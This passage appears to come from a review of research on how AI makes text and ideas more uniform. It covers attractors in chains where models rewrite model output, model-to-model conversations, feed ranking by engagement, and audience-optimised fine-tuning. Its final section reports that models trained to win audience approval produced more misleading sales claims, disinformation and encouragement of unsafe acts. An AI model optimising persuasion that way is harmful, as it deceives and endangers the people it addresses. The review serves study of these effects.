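Switching models therefore restores some variety, but not as much as asking another person. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Models wrote answers about four times as long as people's, which could have distorted the scores, so Davey and colleagues also cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared four-character sequences. By this measure, too, answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between different models. The smallest models sometimes produced gibberish outside English, which made them look more varied than they are because gibberish scores as diverse.

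Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reached a similar result with standard creativity tests. They gave the same verbal tasks to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

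Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what researchers compare. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, including wording, grammar, layout and opening phrases. They put every measure on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D is the average difference between two answers, calculated separately for random answers, answers from different models to the same prompt, and answers from one model to that prompt. N is 1 if switching models makes no difference, and 0 if answers from different models differ as much as random ones do. N was 0.905 when measured by embeddings, 0.341 by shared word sequences, and 0.115 by opening phrases. Models mostly gave similar content in different words, and each model had characteristic openings.

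Embeddings also matched human judgment less well than a method that compared answers sentence by sentence. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. The ratings for similarity of meaning had a correlation of 0.417 with embedding similarity and 0.606 with the sentence-by-sentence method. Embedding similarity barely predicted whether people would find two answers similar in form.

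The same team traced five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by the sentence-by-sentence method. The models in each family differed in size as well as age, so these trends can't show what caused the change. They do suggest that a person who relies on one model may get less variety than before, and that the choice of model may matter more.

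### People who write with AI

People have a hand in most published text, so AI's effect on their work matters at least as much as the similarity of raw AI output. In the best-known early experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write short stories and gave some of them plot ideas from a language model. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, since the loss of variety appeared only when the stories were considered together.

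Later experiments mostly agree that working with AI makes output less varied, but they disagree on how much. An early meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), pooled six measurements from 1,017 participants and found that people working with AI produced less diverse ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an estimate of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of that size means that a random piece of AI-assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a random unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

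That is a small effect for any one task, but it could add up if most writers use similar tools. The effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open tasks like listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan reports that the reduction also appeared when comparing real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. A few studies found that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks without AI, though the evidence is thin.

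Models can narrow a pool of ideas much more when they replace people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in every dataset, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Because that range is so wide, the average is a poor guide to what to expect from a particular task or model.

The loss of variety also depends on which part of the work people hand over to AI. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared people who wrote alone, people who received ideas from AI, and people who had their own ideas but let AI polish the wording. Those who received ideas produced the most uniform metaphors, while polishing left variety largely intact. Without AI, people writing in a second language produced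 a more varied pool of metaphors than native speakers did, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

Help with wording can still reduce differences in style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) compared Indian and American writers with and without AI suggestions. Indian writers moved towards American habits, rather than both groups meeting in the middle, so the suggestions changed the average style as well as reducing the spread around it.

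### Ways to restore variety

Some experiments have found no loss of variety, or even a gain. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed people earlier ideas and asked them to add their own. When many of the earlier ideas came from ChatGPT, the participants' ideas became more diverse as a group, though individually no more creative. This result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because they compared AI ideas with no ideas at all. In the Ashkinaze study, participants who saw no AI ideas still saw other people's ideas, which can also make later ideas more alike.

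*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended Doshi and Hauser's design by having a model write 300 plots as ten different characters. Stories by writers who received these plots kept their diversity. The part of the experiment that involved writers had limited statistical power, which the paper lists as a limitation. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss of diversity in the original experiment came from giving everyone similar plots.

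Users can also ask for variety directly. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A model that would answer a single request with a river then has to add other answers to fill the list. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five simpler changes to their request for metaphors, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety by most embedding measures, and the poet prompt roughly tripled one of them. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers clearly fell, from 48% to about 34%, but the prompts may not have produced many new ideas. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

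*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that even when leading models were asked for diverse output, their teaching materials overlapped 66% more in wording than human teachers' materials did, and were 27% more similar as measured by embeddings. Asking for diversity did increase the variety of numbers in maths problems.

These results don't settle whether developers need to change how they train models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off a model's reasoning, not prompts that ask for variety. Even if such prompts work, most people who want a metaphor will probably type a short request and take the first answer, so the defaults that companies choose may matter more than what a careful user can achieve.

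### New websites, 2022 to 2025

Laboratory tasks can't show whether published writing has narrowed. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on 33 monthly samples of websites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. It uses the oldest saved copy of each page and includes only English pages whose longest paragraph has at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector Pangram v3 classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

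They then tested six common complaints about AI text. For each one, they chose a measurement, calculated it for every month, and correlated it with the amount of AI text in that month's sample. They also asked American adults whether they agreed with each complaint.

| As AI text spreads… | Monthly measurement | Adults who agreed | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity of embeddings | 60.9% | +0.47 | 0.004 |
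| Errors become more common | Share of checked claims found false | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of positive pages | 72.0% | +0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages cite fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Pages become longer and emptier | How far a file compresses | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Shared three-character sequences | 83.0% | +0.24 | 0.17 |

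The data supported the complaints about narrower ideas and more cheerful writing. The average similarity between pages was 33% higher for AI pages than for other pages (0.0701 against 0.0526). Both figures are tiny because the pages cover unrelated subjects. The average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high for AI pages (0.70 against 0.34).

If 35% of new websites are AI-generated, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI pages, so the similarity among AI pages can have a much smaller effect on the overall average. If an AI page and a human page are as different as two human pages, the average similarity would rise from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or about 4%.

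The four complaints that the data did not support could still be true. With 33 months of data, a correlation must be about 0.34 or stronger to be significant, so the tests could easily miss a modest effect. The accuracy test was especially weak because fifty people checked claims from only five articles each, or fewer than eight articles a month. The style test counted three-character sequences, which reflect a page's subject and vocabulary as well as its author's voice. Its correlation did at least point in the direction most adults expected.

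The two positive results are correlations across months, so they can't establish cause. AI text became more common throughout the period, and anything else that rose steadily would also correlate with it. For example, the archive may have saved more advertising pages each month. Advertisements are cheerful and resemble one another whoever writes them, so the samples would have become more positive and more alike even if AI had no effect on the writing. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so the 33 months provide less evidence than 33 independent samples would, and the p-values are probably too small.

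Comparing AI pages directly with human pages avoids mistaking changes over time for effects of AI, but the two groups may still cover different subjects. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text has grown mostly on little-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, and a business's page will sound more positive than a news report whether or not a chatbot helped write it. A stronger test would compare AI and human pages on the same subject from the same month, or follow the same sites before and after their owners started using AI.

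## What happens when machines rewrite machine output

A news summary may pass through several language models before anyone reads it. One model drafts it, another shortens it and a third translates it. Each model may change the text only slightly, but the changes add up when they go in the same direction.

Suppose a program scores texts from 0 (gloomy) to 1 (cheerful), and a model's rewriting follows the rule

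x(next) = 0.14 + 0.8x

A text that scores 0.6 comes out at 0.62, which few readers would notice. A text that scores 0.7 stays at 0.7. Every rewrite removes a fifth of the distance to that resting point, so after n rewrites

x(n) = 0.7 + 0.8ⁿ · (x(0) − 0.7)

A text that starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.64 after ten steps, and one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.72. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to less than 0.09. Real rewriting is also partly random. If each step added a random change with a standard deviation of 0.05, the scores would end up centered on 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

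### Measuring the pull of an attractor

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for such resting points in transmission chains of language models. They started with 20 human texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. A model rephrased each text, continued it, or wrote something new inspired by it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same to the result, and so on for 50 generations. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, task and model, using six models, and tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

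For each property, they fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

final score = I + s · original score

The attractor's position is the score that this line leaves unchanged, and its strength is how little the final score depends on the original:

position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

A strength of 1 means that the original score has no effect on the final one, while a strength of 0 means that differences between texts survive in full. Because the line covers a whole chain, the strength depends on the chain's length. Under the cheerfulness rule, one step has a strength of 0.2 and ten steps together have a strength of 0.89. If every step had the same strength, a strength of 0.5 over 50 generations would require only 0.014 per step.

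Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, by 0.24 to 0.47, and toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing.

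One of the starting texts was a furious message, beginning "You are certainly no friend of mine", to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but politely. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended with advice on forming genuine connections, and when the task was to continue the text, it ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

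This comparison is biased toward the continuing task, because each model received only the previous continuation, so the original words were gone after the first step. A follow-up experiment with one model, Llama 3 8B, is better evidence that freedom matters. Perez and colleagues kept the task the same but varied the size of the changes they asked for, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom made the attractors stronger for every property except length.

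A straight line can describe only one attractor, and some chains may have had more. With two of the models, positivity scores split into two groups, so a single position is a poor guide to where a typical text ended up. Other chains changed abruptly. Mistral 7B, continuing a text about making Chinese chess more accessible, went from 12 hashtags in one generation to 283 in the next, and its later texts contained little else.

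The results also show a problem with choosing models by their first answer. For one starting text, Mistral 7B's first version was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine generations Llama's was much less toxic.

### Which details survive a summary

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested which parts of a story ChatGPT keeps, which a positivity score doesn't show. They gave it the material from five earlier experiments on people. ChatGPT shortened each story, then shortened its own summary, for three steps in all. Each version has only one descendant, so selection acts on the details within a story, which compete for less space at each step.

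ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of detail as people had.

| Details that survived more often | Compared with | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as a shoe that can sprain ankles | Other facts about a product | 52 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in myths | Other details in myths | 8 |
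| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 |

In one story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this negatively. It did not match people exactly, because people at first kept more of the details that went against gender stereotypes and favoured stereotypical ones only later in the chain, while ChatGPT favoured stereotypical ones from the first summary. ChatGPT also kept gossip better than other social information, a difference that did not appear in the human experiment.

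*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* takes the similarity as a sign that biases found in the laboratory also shape ordinary culture, since the models learned from human writing on the internet. That is plausible, though ChatGPT's later training may also have contributed to the similarity.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, which the next two largely repeated. These biases can therefore matter after a single summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested only one version of ChatGPT, from January 2023, and one prompt, which asked for a shorter story.

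A preference for bad news seems to conflict with the cheerful tone of AI-written web pages. The difference may come from the task. A model that summarises a story mostly selects from events already in it, and the bad events may make the story worth telling. A model that continues a text or takes inspiration from it has to supply its own material, and Perez and colleagues found more positive attractors for both tasks than for rephrasing. So the same model could make a collection of news summaries gloomier and a collection of new essays more cheerful.

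### Repeated editing by newer models

The telephone-game experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They told the model to improve the writing but preserve every claim and number. At a temperature of 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text. Every abstract eventually reached a version that the model returned word for word, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, 44% of the abstracts still changed in the final revision, but the average change was only about half a percent.

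A Gemini model judged ten of the sets and chose the final version every time. The average clarity score it gave rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5. Models may share biases that human readers don't, so this is weaker evidence of improvement than a human panel would provide.

The abstracts settled quickly, each on a different text fairly close to its original. Wu and colleagues compared each abstract only with its own other versions, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the abstracts became more alike in style. The small changes fit the earlier finding that strict instructions weaken attraction. However, Wu and colleagues did not track toxicity or positivity, so the strengths of attraction measured in older models may not hold for GPT-5.5.

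Shorter texts can fall into loops. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had several models, most of them older, rephrase the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they soon began repeating earlier outputs. Qwen 2.5 alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama 3.1 alternated between two other sentences with the same meaning.

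Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and longer starting sentences generally did too. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often did. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o mini alternated with the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. Perez and colleagues also mixed two models in one chain, and the attractor usually fell between the two models' own attractors.

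*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that code converged in a similar way when models repeatedly rewrote it to make it more readable.

### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Loops that alternate between words and pictures lose much more of the original. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model, Stable Diffusion XL, draw a picture from a prompt and another, LLaVA, describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at each of seven temperatures, for 700 runs. Neither model received further training, so the changes came from repetition, not from the models learning from their own output.

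One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures soon showed people reading in a library. The library grew grander, and the run ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or rustic buildings. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

A description of 50 words omits most of what is in a picture, and the image model has to fill the gaps with whatever usually accompanies those words. When Hintze and colleagues combined four image models with four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image model.

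The experiment's best-known figure, that all 700 runs converged on just 12 motifs, is less reliable than the general pattern. It comes from a method that divides any collection into clusters and estimates how many describe it best. The estimate was mostly between 15 and 20 clusters for single temperatures, but 12 for all the temperatures together. Hintze and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the temperatures share the same motifs. But adding pictures cannot remove motifs that were already present, so the drop also suggests that the count is imprecise.

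The instructions probably also influenced which generic images the process ended on. LLaVA had to describe every picture "in vivid, artistic terms", a style that suits a stormy lighthouse better than a car park. A request for plain descriptions might have produced a different set of generic images.

The images these loops settle on may not be permanent. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, images became stable after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif hundreds of rounds later. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop that began from text or from photographs chosen for their emotions. That loop also settled quickly, as consecutive images generally had a similarity above 0.75 from the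 second round onward.

### Why chains reveal the learner

Chains of people also drift towards what their members find natural. In one experiment that Hintze and colleagues describe, people learned a mathematical relationship from examples and passed it on. The relationship tended to become a rising straight line, whatever it was at the start. The bias can be too weak to notice in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. Each learner had only a weak tendency to remove unpredictable variation, yet the variation gradually disappeared.

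Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish explained this kind of result mathematically in 2007. Their learners have a prior, p(h), which is the probability they give each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. A learner sees data d from the previous learner and updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d)

The learner then picks one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Now suppose that, across many chains, the hypotheses already occur as often as the prior predicts. The data will then occur with frequencies p(d), and the next learners will choose h with probability

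sum over d of p(h | d) · p(d) = p(h)

So once the chains match the prior, they continue to match it. Under fairly general conditions, chains that start elsewhere approach it too.

For example, suppose learners expect a new verb to be regular with a probability of 0.8. Speakers who believe it is regular use the regular form 90% of the time, and speakers who believe it is irregular use the regular form 10% of the time. Each learner hears the verb once. If x is the share of chains in which the current speaker believes the verb is regular, Bayes' rule gives

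x(next) = 0.374 + 0.532x

This has the same form as the cheerfulness rule, and its resting point is the prior, 0.8. If the first speaker in every chain believes the verb is irregular, 68% of learners believe it is regular after three steps and 77% after five. If learners heard more examples, the share would rise more slowly but still settle at 80%.

The result depends on how learners choose between hypotheses. If they always picked the likelier one, each would believe the form they heard, and the share of regular verbs would settle at 50%. But if speakers used the expected form only 70% of the time, one irregular example would not outweigh the prior, and every learner would believe the verb was regular. The share of regular verbs would be lower than learners expected in the first case and higher in the second. If learners had different priors, there would also be no single prior to converge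 on.

Chains can also get stuck. Geng and colleagues point out that a chain converges to a single distribution only if it has just one set of states in which it can end up and does not move through those states in a fixed cycle. Qwen's chain broke the second condition by alternating between two sentences about a prologue. GPT-5.5's abstracts at a temperature of 0 broke the first, because each settled on a different text.

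Whether language models have priors in this sense is uncertain. A model that rephrases an insult may not be inferring a hypothesis from data. Perez and colleagues avoid the question by defining an attractor using only the scores of the input and output texts. The looser version of the idea still fits the evidence, since the output reflects the model more when the task requires it to preserve less.

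### Models in conversation

In a conversation between two models, each message responds to everything the models have already said. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's behaviour and safety. When two copies of Claude talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, so a small tendency grew with every turn.

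Some later models from other companies do something similar. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) recorded 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models, which were given no task, only an open invitation to explore. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached spiritual or symbolic exchanges within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The attractor therefore appears in models from several companies, but not in both Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the stage each conversation had reached, so the results may depend on what that model counts as spiritual.

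The setting affects the theme that models converge on. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompts that kept models focused on their own processing led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim subjective experience. Descriptions of this state were more alike across the three families than descriptions of any comparison state. The models had no conversation partner, so a sustained prompt alone can apparently lead different models to a common theme.

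Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of the same model and then between different models. Debates between copies of one model ended in a region of embedding space characteristic of that model, and the region was much the same when the debaters had no assigned sides. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself.

When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than those from their separate conversations. The influence was unequal. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's:

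| Model | Average movement towards partner |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67% |
| Nemotron | 59% |
| Gemini Flash | 54% |
| Claude Haiku | 27% |

Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting more on the conversation. So a model's habits could spread further in a mixed group than its share of the messages would suggest. But partners explain only part of the movement. Models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint, typically by about 80% of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints.

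Models that shared a style could still differ in opinion. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, whichever side they had to argue, but Grok kept a strong position throughout. Larger simulations that Ko and Geiping cite found more agreement. In one, copies of the same model converged through debate, and logical fallacies contributed measurably. In another, models tended to move towards the scientific consensus, so models can also converge on an accurate position.

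### Conventions in groups of models

Groups of models can also converge on an arbitrary choice. In an experiment published in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired up models from a larger population. The two models in each pair chose a name from a list and earned points if their choices matched. Each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations came to use the same name.

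This is positive frequency dependence. Once a name has a small lead, choosing it is more likely to produce a match, so the lead grows. An early accident can therefore decide the outcome, whereas a rewriting chain with one strong attractor gradually loses all trace of its starting point. But some names won more often than others even when individual models had no clear preference at the start, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the group's bias. A large enough minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention.

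### Adding people, new material and selection

These experiments mostly exclude human editors, new human writing and audiences that pass on some texts more than others. The cheerfulness rule can show how much each might matter. Under this rule, a machine rewriting a population of posts makes 14% of the non-cheerful posts cheerful in each round and removes the cheer from 6% of the cheerful ones. The table starts with 10% cheerful posts and changes one condition at a time.

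| Condition | Cheerful after ten rounds | Resting point |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rewriting only | 64% | 70% |
| Editors undo half of each round's change | 49% | 70% |
| A fifth of each round's posts are new human posts, 40% of them cheerful | 53% | 53% |
| Readers pass on other posts 50% more often than cheerful ones | 35% | 35% |

Editors who undo half of the machine's changes slow the drift but don't change where it ends. To change that, they would have to push posts towards a different style. New human posts do change it, even when they make up only a fifth of the total, because they affect the average about as strongly as the machine does.

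People can also affect variety. Ideas became more diverse in the Ashkinaze study, but a person took part at every step, so the result doesn't contradict the sameness seen in the image loops.

The number of rounds also matters. Software agents may exchange hundreds of messages without a person stepping in, but many published texts probably pass through a model only once or twice. After two rounds of machine rewriting alone, the share of cheerful posts would be 32%, still far from the resting point. For texts rewritten so few times, a model's first changes predict the result better than its attractor does.

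Selection has the largest effect in this example. The resting point is 35% when readers favour the other posts by 50%, but it would be 86% if they favoured cheerful posts by the same amount. The machine rewrites posts the same way in both cases.

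## What engagement, markets and machine selectors favour

The cheerfulness example assumed that readers preferred some posts to others. Researchers have measured what audiences prefer, mainly in news headlines and social media posts. They have also begun to measure what ranking systems and AI models favour, since these now make many of the selections before a person sees anything.

### What people click on, remember and copy

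People's content biases lean towards bad news. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 randomised trials from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on its visitors. The trials covered about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks. Negative words made people more likely to click, and because the competing headlines led to the same story, the importance of the events can't explain the difference. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds a similar bias when readers choose articles to post, so a negative article can gain an advantage in both clicks and shares.

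In the human experiments that Acerbi and Stubbersfield repeated with ChatGPT, people retelling a text kept facts about dangers more often than other facts. This bias makes sense if ignoring a real danger does more harm than worrying about an imaginary one, but it also helps false warnings spread.

Cultural items are copied more when they are already popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to more than 14,000 people on a website. Some people saw only the songs. The researchers assigned everyone else to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Showing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and it also made it harder to predict which songs would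 become hits. The songs that people liked best without any counts rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but much of the remaining variation was due to luck. "Lockdown", a song of middling appeal, came first in one world and fortieth in another.

This is positive frequency dependence, so anyone who can fake an early lead benefits. A producer with a thousand machine-made songs also has a thousand chances at a lucky start.

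### Ranking by engagement and ranking by request

Emotional language about moral issues seems to spread well. William Brady and colleagues reported this for Twitter in 2017, but later replications gave mixed results. Such studies also do not show whether the ranking algorithm favours emotional posts or people follow emotional accounts.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Users then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

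| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means the average tweet the algorithm chose was angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by engagement, so time spent is a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they get.

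Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. They were also more one-sided, because nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A larger pool of tweets might have contained more civil posts from opponents, which users might have welcomed.

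The audit measured which tweets gained exposure, and a change in exposure need not change readers' opinions. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' hostility towards political opponents. Those experiments could not measure slower effects on authors, who may learn to write what the algorithm promotes.

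### Calming models and angry audiences

Ranking made Twitter feeds angrier, but in the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues, models removed almost all rudeness. The Price equation shows how such opposing effects combine. Suppose a fifth of posts are angry, and an angry post leaves 50% more copies than any other post. People run some of the copies through a language model, which calms half of the angry ones it receives. If s is the advantage of angry posts (here 0.5) and c is the fraction of all angry copies that the model calms, the angry share p becomes

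p′ = (1 − c) · p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

If 40% of copies go through the model, c is 0.2. Selection adds 7.3 percentage points to the angry share and rewriting subtracts 5.5, so the share rises from 20% to 21.8%. The advantage of angry posts then shrinks as they become common, because they increasingly compete with one another. In the long run, their share settles at

p* = 1 − c(1 + s)/s

or at zero if this is negative.

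| Copies that go through the model | Angry share after one round | Long-run angry share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 70% |
| 40% | 22% | 40% |
| 60% | 19% | 10% |
| 80% | 16% | 0% |

The same model and readers can therefore make a platform angrier or calmer, depending on how much of its content the model handles. The 2023 audit measured ranking and the chains measured rewriting, so neither shows where a real platform would fall in this table.

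Even the sign of s varies between platforms. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words. Positive posts received more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, and a fully positive score was associated with roughly 35% more engagement than a neutral one. People who post in front of colleagues and possible employers may have good reasons to reward cheerfulness.

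An AI detector scored each LinkedIn post from 0 to 1 for how much AI had contributed to it. Among posts by the same author, a 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more engagement. The AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive, so tone doesn't explain the association. Greater length statistically accounted for 60% of it, and having fewer links for another 34%. A post twice as long as the author's others received 24% more engagement, while one with a link received 17% less. Requests for comments were also associated with more engagement, but only 3% of posts contained one, so they explained little of the association between AI use and engagement.

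AI may increase a style's fitness by raising both the number of posts and the engagement each one gets. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting histories gained 5.6% in engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. Multiplied together, these give about 17% more total engagement. The same calculation gives a loss of about 4% for authors whose scores barely changed. But these authors chose when to use AI, so other changes may explain the difference. Someone launching a business, for example, might start posting more often, writing longer posts and using AI at the same time.

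### Models trained on what an audience chooses

The anger table assumes that the model calms posts regardless of what readers prefer. A company that tracks its sales or clicks can instead train its model to produce the kind of content its audience chose before, and production then changes in the same direction as selection.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

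The audience consisted of GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor. Each character read two messages about the same source, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the message that most characters chose, by minimising

loss = −log P(winning message | source)

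Text feedback adds a second task, predicting all 20 characters' comments on the two messages:

loss = −log P(winning message | source) − sum of log P(comment | source, messages)

The model may learn from comments which part of a message worked. With text feedback, Qwen's win rate against its untrained version was 50.5% in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama's was 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%, respectively.

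El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged messages | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
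| Election disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

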